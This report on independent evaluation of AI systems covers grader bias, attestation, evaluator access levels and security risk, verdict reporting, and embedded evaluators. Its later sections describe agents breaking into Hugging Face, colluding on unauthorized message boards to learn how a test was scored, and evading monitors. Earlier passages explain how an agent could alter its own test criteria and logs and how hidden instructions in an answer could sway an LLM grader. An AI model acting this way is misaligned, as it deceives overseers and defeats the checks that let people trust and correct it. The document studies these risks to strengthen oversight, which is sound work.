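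A grader may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. To test for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again. If a grader chose its own wrong answer 35% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, only the extra 5 percentage points would count as self-preference. They applied this check to four earlier experiments, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the graders' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

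The remaining bias was still noticeable in some graders. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure of size) showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers. The excess was about 5 percentage points for the model with 7 billion parameters and about 12 for the one with 32 billion. These results cover only one model series and one set of prompts, so they can't establish a general trend, but they are a reason not to assume that larger graders are fairer.

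AI judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families judge pairs of answers to 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, to avoid mistaking a family's strong answers for bias in its judge. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average. For comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in one AlpacaEval top-ten ranking was 1.09 points.

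Familiar wording seems to explain much of the family effect. For the judges, text from their own family was about twice as predictable, word by word, as text from other families. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the effect.

The newest study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), had eight models in use in 2026 answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. The table gives approximate averages for four of the judges, calculated from the published results.

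| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the other seven judges gave them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Uncertainty could explain part of the Qwen result. A judge that ranks partly at random moves every answer toward the middle of the list, which helps a model whose answers belong near the bottom. But random ranking cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own middling answers close to the top. The study has not yet compared the rankings with those of physicians, so the other seven judges' average is only a reference point and may be wrong. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

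Hiding the names of the models is not enough to prevent favoritism. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who wrote each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

Precise criteria do not stop models from favouring their own answers when they act as judges either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used pass-or-fail requirements that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. If such a judge wrongly passed 20 of 200 failures by unrelated models, it would wrongly pass more than 30 of 200 of its own. The bias was much smaller than when judges chose between two answers.

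Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it, and such judges can still share errors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for grading and keeping it out of every system under test. It warns that even then, overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias.

For the housing agent, the evaluator should choose a grader unrelated to the laboratory's model and have people grade a random sample of the same answers. When a grader compares two answers, the evaluator should also run each comparison in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of pairs, which was a larger problem than graders favoring answers from models in their own family.

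### Private variants and selective scores

A developer can gain by giving one evaluator several versions of its model and publishing only the best result, just as it can by choosing among the results of several evaluators. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies could test private variants on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they disliked. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

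Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each one's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average. With three variants, it would be about 8.5 points too high. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is probably genuine, but luck also tends to raise its score. Retesting the winner on new questions would remove most of that luck.

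A company could also test one variant and release another under a similar name. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because companies keep changing models until release and often afterwards. A leaderboard should therefore report how many variants a company tried and list a score for a product only if the score came from that exact version.

### Checking for a silent substitution

If a company publishes its model file, anyone can compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the tested version's. With a secret model, an outside evaluator usually sees only the model's answers and has to infer from them whether the model has changed.

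To check whether the released model is the one it tested, an evaluator can save the tested model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, sending each prompt many times because answers vary. After release, the evaluator sends the same prompts from an ordinary customer account and compares the two sets of answers with a statistical test.

An evaluator needs many requests to detect a small change. Suppose the tested version refuses 90% of harmful requests and a cheaper substitute refuses 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluator needs to send about 680 harmful requests to each version. If the company sends only one customer request in ten to the substitute, the difference shrinks to half a percentage point, and the evaluator needs to send about 58,000 requests each to the tested version and the service customers use.

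An evaluator can detect differences between two models by comparing the wording of their answers, even when every safety score is the same. For example, when asked to suggest a name for a cat, both models may give acceptable answers but choose particular names at very different rates.

A positive result shows that something changed, but not that the system became less safe, since new background instructions or different settings can also alter the wording of its responses. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a company that recognizes the evaluator's prompts could send only those to the original model. The prompts should therefore look like normal traffic and come from accounts that the company cannot connect to the evaluator.

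### Attestation step by step

Attestation replaces this guesswork with a signed record of what ran. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a prototype for evaluations in which the developer will not show its model and the evaluator will not show its questions. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

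1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a fingerprint of that software with a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the evaluator check this signature. The developer then sends its model in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends its test program and questions the same way.
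4. The environment decrypts everything, takes fingerprints of the model, program and questions, and runs the test.
5. It releases only an overall score. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. An outsider checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key and confirms that the software fingerprint matches the published version.
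7. When the model later serves customers, another sealed environment checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

An attested evaluation that stopped at step 6 would establish which model earned the score, but customers could still receive a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the test stage on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

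| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

The sealed environment cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor for the same work. The factor of 21.7 in the paper's summary is the cost of an ordinary processor relative to a graphics processor. The sealed environment therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. At these rates, a test that used 10 million tokens would take about two months and cost $580 on one sealed machine, compared with 14 hours and $12 on the graphics processor.

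Most of this gap comes from the lack of a graphics processor. Some newer graphics processors can run in protected mode, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to reduce the extra cost to about five times, though they have not measured it. When they wrote, protection could not extend across several graphics processors, which ruled out models too large for one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one model without disclosing the model. It then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave these answers to these questions. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a hardware maker.

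The drawback is that the proof is slow to produce, because it has to cover all the arithmetic the model performs. Schnabl and colleagues call one such system "orders of magnitude slower" than their own method, but they did not time it. If it were 1,000 times slower, a one-hour test would take about six weeks. Their comparison is too rough for budgeting, so an evaluator should ask for timings on a model of the relevant size.

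Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed environments also protect different secrets. In the basic arrangement for a proof, the developer sees the questions because it needs them to produce the proof. The sealed environment hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. An evaluator with a secret test would therefore prefer attestation, while one with a public test and little trust in hardware makers might accept the computation a proof requires.

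Researchers have found ways to attack sealed environments, so trust in the hardware is a concern. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. But each additional maker increases the risk of a leak, since breaking one environment is enough to expose the model or the questions.

### What a signature cannot prove

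Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs show what ran, but they don't show whether the test was good. If the contractor supplied 100 easy rent applications and the housing agent handled them all correctly, the evaluator would get a valid signature on a perfect score. The signature would be just as valid if the grader had been biased or if poor elicitation had failed to reveal a dangerous ability.

The procedure can prove that a compressed model file came from the original model, but someone still has to test whether the two behave alike. The prototype's compressed version of Llama answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics processor, although differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

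Developers could also repeat an attested test and publish the best run. The same compressed model's scores on the knowledge questions varied from 48.6% to 52.6% across the prototype's three processor setups, mostly because of randomness in how it generates answers. The public log should therefore record every run when it starts, including any the developer later abandons.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them are no longer true. Fingerprints make changes to the model easy to detect, because the certificate no longer matches once the laboratory changes the file. But the housing agent's behavior could also change if the contractor rewrote its instructions or the state moved its income records to a new database. So the certificate should include fingerprints of the contractor's code and instructions, and the evaluator should list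 the outside services it assumes will stay the same.

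## What passes between the developer and the verifier

A certificate with the right fingerprints shows which version of a system an evaluator tested. The parties still have to settle what the developer claims about that version, what the evaluator may see and what kind of answer the evaluator gives. The verifier interface is the agreed channel for these exchanges. It would consist of a contract, some accounts and a report for the housing agent, but might be only a few lines of code for an automated grader.

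### From claim to verdict

| Step | What the assessed party does | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what is true of the system, and for which version, tools and uses | Accepts the claim or asks for a more precise one |
| Test plan | Comments on feasibility and security | Fixes the tests, pass marks and permitted deviations |
| Access | Supplies accounts, documents and a contact person | Records what it received and what it did not |
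| Test run | Keeps the version unchanged | Runs the tests and logs every attempt, including failed and repeated ones |
| Further evidence | Supplies it or gives a reason for refusing, by a deadline | Explains which requirement depends on it |
| Verdict | Corrects factual errors | Gives an outcome for each requirement, with the evidence |
| Lapse | Reports changes to the system | Renews or withdraws the verdict |

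The claim needs a defined scope, because no test could confirm that the housing agent "is safe". A usable claim would apply only to version 2.3 of the agent, running on a specified model, with permission to read income records but not change them and to approve up to $1,500 a month. The claim would be that, under these conditions, hidden instructions in an uploaded document cause a wrongful approval in no more than 1% of attempts. If the contractor later lets the agent change income records, the claim no longer covers it.

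The claim also determines what the evaluator needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirming a developer's own evaluation from testing the same claim by other methods. An evaluator confirming the contractor's results mainly needs the contractor's test records and enough access to repeat the important tests, while one using its own methods needs much more time with the agent.

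Some of the test plan can't be settled until the evaluator has the system. In its early work, the AI Security Institute registered its procedure for elicitation (bringing out a model's best performance) in advance, but not the final prompts and settings, which it tuned on the model. It used different tasks for tuning and testing because reusing tasks would have inflated the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, would also have evaluators register the deviations they will allow, check the questions and scoring code before the run, and write down the score they expect.

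### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines time, access to the model and information about it, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
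|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model, read its written reasoning, try a version without safety training, switch safety filters on and off | Sensitive topics in the training data, background instructions, available tools, brief statements about internal results, how the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data, change how it selects words, see the probability of each word | Detailed settings and a full description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
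| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change the model's internal calculations, set a new training objective, inspect the filters directly | Breakdown of the training data, complete internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to find only obvious weaknesses, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and the result depends on how skillfully they write them. Evaluators may easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They could also raise a false alarm by finding a dangerous ability in the version without safety training and reporting it as a danger of the product, although the product's filters would block it. Repeating the test with the filters on would correct this error, if there is time.

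AL2 makes rare behavior easier to measure. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see word probabilities can calculate the chance of a short, known answer directly. This calculation works poorly for an agent, because many different sequences of actions can lead to the same harm.

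Further training at AL2 can also uncover abilities that safety training has hidden, but it can create a false alarm if it teaches the model something new. The evaluator can guard against this by giving a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model then performs just as well, the training data probably supplied the ability. AL2 still misses behavior that neither the evaluator's questions nor its training data trigger.

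AL3 probably gives the most accurate results. On models whose files are public, researchers have used internal access to find harmful behavior that they had missed by questioning the models alone. But when Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried such access on a closed commercial model. Internal access can also cause false alarms, because an evaluator who changes a model's internal calculations may produce behavior that no user could cause, and a pattern that researchers label "lying" may reflect something else.

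The labels are imprecise. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as short of time, yet give them the same minimum time as AL2 evaluators. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, have adopted the three levels but put a model's raw reasoning and its background instructions in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An evaluator should therefore list exactly what it received and not just name a level.

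### What evaluators have received

Evaluators have often had much less time than any of these levels requires. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail.

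The type of access has varied more. OpenAI has at times let outsiders train its models further and see the probabilities the models assign to words. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and explained how the filters work and what their known weaknesses are. OpenAI also told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement helps an evaluator notice that it has missed something, but the evaluator cannot check the statement without seeing the results.

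Charnock and colleagues relied on public information up to January 2026, so they may have missed further access that companies gave in private. The embedded assessments that followed have allowed more time, and Apollo Research's pilot lasted four months.

An evaluator can also gain time by starting tests on an earlier version of the model, an option the AI Security Institute has considered. The verdict should then name the earlier version, unless the evaluator repeats enough of the tests on the final version to show that the results carry over.

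### Which access creates which risk

Deeper access also increases what a thief could steal or a careless evaluator could leak. The RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates eight types of access against eight security risks. It draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

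"Theft" in the table means copying the model, "rebuilding" means learning enough to make a similar one, and "tampering" means altering it. "Bypass" means getting past its safeguards, and "misuse" means using its abilities to cause harm. "Leak" means accidental exposure, "logins" means stolen credentials, and "overstay" means access that continues after the evaluation ends.

| Access to | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Bypass | Misuse | Leak | Logins | Overstay |
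|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
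| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this access, "medium" that the access makes it noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The ability to change a model is the most dangerous type of access overall, but even ordinary question-and-answer access rates high for bypassing safeguards. Developers often ask evaluators to try this, and the danger is that a successful method reaches someone else.

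These are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. A dash in the matrix does not prove that there is no risk. For example, the row for connected tools has a dash for stolen logins, although another table in the same report links the two. Most of the incidents they describe did not involve evaluators. The closest case is Meta's 2023 release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, after which the whole model appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had given those researchers the model file, which an evaluator working through the developer's servers never receives.

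The matrix is more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to allow an evaluation. Accounts that expire automatically reduce the risk of overstaying, and secure environments that prevent copying reduce the risk of theft.

Some precautions interfere with the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review patterns in evaluators' queries, but the AI Security Institute wanted guarantees that developers would not log its queries, so that its tests would stay secret. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to record the time, account and volume of use, while the evaluator keeps the content and discloses it to a neutral party if something looks suspicious. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. Nobody could then re-check the verdict later unless a copy survived, so the neutral party could hold an encrypted copy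 of the transcripts.

### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need. It especially wants to protect training data and model files, and it expects assessors to prove they can keep secrets before they see any. It also notes that repeating an evaluation takes a lot of time and computing power, and that an exact repeat may be impossible without revealing trade secrets.

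Charnock and colleagues take seriously the concerns about giving evaluators access to a model. Word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, and an evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer's staff have to set up and supervise the access. A longer evaluation may delay a release, and if the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime, the evaluator may end up testing a version that customers will never use.

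Their replies address the concern about secrets better than the concern about delay. A developer can provide many tools through its own servers, so that the model file never leaves them, or let the evaluator work on its premises. It can appoint one person to handle requests, and standard terms would save both sides from negotiating each evaluation from scratch. Deeper access can also shorten a test, because an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer attempts. These measures can't reduce a four-week evaluation to one week, so a developer that wants a full evaluation has to include the time in its release schedule.

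The two groups of researchers seem to disagree about AL2. Charnock and colleagues think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and believe companies could provide it now. But AL2 includes further training, which is in the most dangerous row of the matrix. Much of the disagreement disappears if the evaluator trains a separate copy of the model that never serves customers, because the evaluator then cannot tamper with the product. The copy may have lost its safeguards, however, so the developer should delete it when the evaluation ends.

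"Minimum necessary" is a sensible principle, but the developer should not be the only judge of what is necessary. Some refusals will still be justified. For example, the laboratory in the housing example may be unable to show certain records without exposing other customers. Even when a refusal is justified, the verifier does not know what the withheld evidence would have shown.

### Three possible outcomes

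For each requirement, the evaluator should report one of three outcomes: met, not met, or could not be assessed. The third corresponds to the "insufficient evidence" finding that Kalkar and colleagues propose, which stops a company from passing by withholding evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments. Counting missing evidence as a failure would also be a mistake. Evidence may be missing because the laboratory refused to cooperate, and the verifier could then blame a contractor with a sound agent for a fault that nobody has found.

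If the agency treats the third outcome as a pass, that outcome will not discourage developers from withholding evidence. For an essential requirement, the agency should wait until somebody supplies the evidence. Evaluators can also abuse the outcome to avoid telling a client that the system failed. They should have to state what evidence would settle the question, who has it and when they asked for it.

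Evidence can also be too weak even when nobody withholds anything. A simple rule for the 1% limit on hidden instructions is to return "met" only if the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and "not met" only if it can be 95% confident that the rate is above it. If no attempt succeeds, the highest plausible failure rate U after n independent attempts satisfies

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05

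After 100 attempts without a failure, U is about 3%, which is still too high to show that the agent is within the limit. The evaluator would need 299 such attempts. With 1,000 attempts, up to four failures would mean "met", 16 or more would mean "not met", and anything in between would leave the question open. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get no clear verdict about 56% of the time with 1,000 attempts, and about 8% of the time with 3,000. A developer that limits the number of queries therefore makes a good system less likely to get a clear verdict.

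### What the verdict should report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. They wrote them for chemical and biological benchmarks but expect many to apply in other fields. The criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test concerns, and what a given score would show about it
- the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers
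- the exact version, the safeguards in use and the methods of elicitation
- average and best results, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
- how people performed on the same test, or another comparison
- the conclusion, what would prove it wrong, and any disagreement about it

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. The score covers only the reporting, so a full description of a bad test can get full marks. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

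A test may support one verdict but not the opposite one. On a laboratory troubleshooting test that McCaslin and colleagues use as an example, a model that scores below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, almost certainly lacks an expert's skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. The evaluator should work out before the test which verdicts each possible score could support.

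### A complete record for the housing agent

The following record, with invented figures, adapts these criteria to the housing agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 2.3 and the laboratory's model of June 3, with fingerprints of the agent's code and instructions |
| Tools and permitted use | Reads uploaded documents and income records; approves rent assistance up to $1,500 a month; does not handle appeals |
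| Safeguards | Contractor's document filter on, with a second test with it off |
| Test plan | In the state auditor's hands two weeks before access began; repeats only after technical faults |
| Access received | The agent, its code and its logs for 15 business days |
| Access refused | The model's written reasoning; the laboratory's deletion logs |
| Elicitation | Attacks tuned on 200 practice documents, none of them in the test |
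| Grading | A program checks approvals; two caseworkers judge each rejection separately and agree in 94% of cases |
| Deviations | 14 repeat attempts after the income database stopped responding |
| Logs | Complete transcripts with the evaluator; encrypted copy with the state auditor |
| Disagreement | The contractor disputes four of the 19 wrongful rejections; the verdict would be the same without them |
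| Lapse | After six months, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools, filter or approval limit changes, or if someone publishes an attack that defeats the filter |

| Requirement | Evidence | Uncertainty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions cause a wrongful approval in no more than 1% of attempts | 3 of 1,000 attempts succeeded; 41 of 1,000 with the filter off | 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.8% for attacks of this kind | Met |
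| The agent wrongly rejects no more than 2% of eligible applicants with poor English | 19 of 400 test applications; caseworkers wrongly rejected 6 of the same 400 | 95% confidence that the rate is above 3.1% | Not met |
| The laboratory deletes income records within 30 days | A written assurance; the laboratory refused to show deletion logs, citing other customers' privacy | No measurement | Could not be assessed |

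The agency would learn much less from a single "fail." The contractor has to repair the second problem, but only the laboratory can resolve the third, perhaps by showing deletion logs with other customers' details removed. If the laboratory still refuses, the dispute could go to an arbitrator. The agency can also see from the record that the first result depends heavily on the contractor's filter, because the attacks succeeded about 14 times as often without it.

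The first result covers only attacks like the ones the evaluator tried. A more inventive attacker might do better, so the verdict can become outdated even if the agent stays the same. The AI Security Institute likewise listed outsiders' discovery of new ways around safeguards as a reason to retest a system.

### When software calls the verifier

The contractor may change the agent's instructions every week, which is too often for people to repeat the whole evaluation. A program could instead call an automated verifier before each update and send it the same information as the record: the requirement, the version's fingerprint, the tools and the permitted use. The verifier would run the tests and return one of the three outcomes, with the number of attempts, the uncertainty, the location of the logs and an expiry date. If a requirement needs a caseworker's judgment, the verifier should return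 "could not be assessed" and pass the question to a person.

Programmers need to handle this third outcome carefully, because software can easily mistake an empty list of failures for success. If the income database is down, every test may crash before it produces a result, and a verifier that only counts failures will find none. An empty list is good evidence after 1,000 completed tests, but it is not evidence at all if every test crashed. The update should go ahead only after the verifier has explicitly reported "met" for each requirement.

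The agent must not be able to alter the criteria, the logs or the verdict. If it can write to the machine that runs the tests, it might raise the permitted failure rate, delete a failed attempt or change "not met" to "met". It might do so without any wish to deceive, for example if the contractor rewarded it during training whenever an update was approved. The evaluator should therefore keep the criteria on a machine that neither the agent nor the contractor can change. The harness should immediately send each log entry to a file on that machine that accepts additions but not edits. A separate program should sign the verdict with a key that the agent cannot reach.

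When a language model does the grading, the agent could also influence the verdict through its answers. Hurel and colleagues recount that in 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. An answer from the housing agent could likewise contain a hidden instruction to mark it as correct. To check for this, the evaluator can add such instructions to answers it knows are wrong and see whether the grader still rejects them.

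People can interfere with the evidence as well. Writing about embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine its independence. They also say a developer has good reasons to log what evaluators do, since this can reveal misuse or work outside the agreed scope. The evaluator should keep its own log, so that if either side changes its records, the other can show the difference.

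## Evaluators working inside the developer

The laboratory in the housing example refused to hand over its deletion logs because they contained other customers' details. An evaluator working in the laboratory's offices could read the logs on a company computer without taking a copy. Embedded evaluators can examine this kind of evidence, but they work among the people they are assessing, often on their equipment, and depend on their cooperation every day.

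Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should have the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. Evaluators could in principle have this access remotely, but working in the office makes it easier to follow up a surprising answer, and the developer does not have to send credentials for sensitive systems over the internet. METR, an evaluator, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

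Inspectors in older fields also work on site under restrictions. A bank inspected by the European Central Bank must give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. International nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points in a declared facility, and the host state may send someone to accompany them.

The argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies rests on how those companies now use their own models. Most outside evaluators test a model through the developer's servers shortly before release, when the company may already have used it to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. The damage a model could do in these roles depends on its permissions, its tasks and the people or programs watching it, none of which a remote tester sees. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that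 hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models during testing that it had initially missed.

### One evaluator at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal agents. He was looking for weaknesses that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developer did not intend, might exploit. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and its staff answered questions throughout. METR mentions no refused requests, but the exercise covered only a subset of the systems.

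Rein found several new vulnerabilities and concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not every attack. METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report. Anthropic had fixed some of the vulnerabilities by the time METR announced the exercise, including one that it fixed less than a day after Rein found it.

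Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. The public got a short notice in March and longer extracts in May. Delaying publication is reasonable while flaws remain unfixed. Restricting what Rein's colleagues could read is a bigger problem, because he had done all the work and they were best placed to catch his mistakes.

Rein also gave Anthropic examples of covert attacks and a small set of test questions for improving its monitors. METR takes no fees from developers, so this was not the kind of paid advice that auditing rules forbid. But if METR returns to test monitors that Anthropic improved with this material, it will partly be judging its own work, so someone other than Rein should run the test.

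### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, a different team went to OpenAI to find out what the company's agents had done during the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and joined under a contract with METR.

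On July 29 they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, and any cooperation between agents. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

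OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after July 13. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did to Hugging Face, but they could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier.

The investigators planned a single two-day visit but ended up spending six days there over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the last visit, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

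Wijk and colleagues then checked how complete the new set was by drawing 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the relevant activity. With 100 messages, such an estimate can easily be off by six percentage points in either direction, and OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The check was still much better than relying on OpenAI's word, and any evaluator whose evidence comes from the assessed party could copy it.

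The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also had to request infrastructure data instead of searching for it themselves. As the closed model shows, giving evaluators the same access as staff can still leave them without the most important evidence.

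Technical independence was the weakest part of the investigation. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could have lied without their noticing. A rival company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI was very unlikely to send its secrets to a competitor's servers. An openly available model running on OpenAI's premises might have worked as a second reader.

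They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, and the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also drew on the investigation in its own report, which the investigators did not check or see before publication.

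OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their conclusions, but write that they were aware the report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. This is direct evidence that the prospect of future access can influence a report even when no fee is involved.

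When METR wrote about such incidents the day before the agreement, it had a larger investigation in mind. The Decoder reports that METR would have traced the misbehavior to particular training runs and assessed whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which it thought could take weeks or months. In six days, METR produced a narrower account of events.

### Three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring

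Another exercise was already under way at OpenAI when that investigation began. From July 21 to August 11, Rein and Kaufman tried to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and to determine whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Rein was the evaluator who had worked at Anthropic in March, and Kaufman came from Redwood. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

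OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators on site, and the company's devices never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

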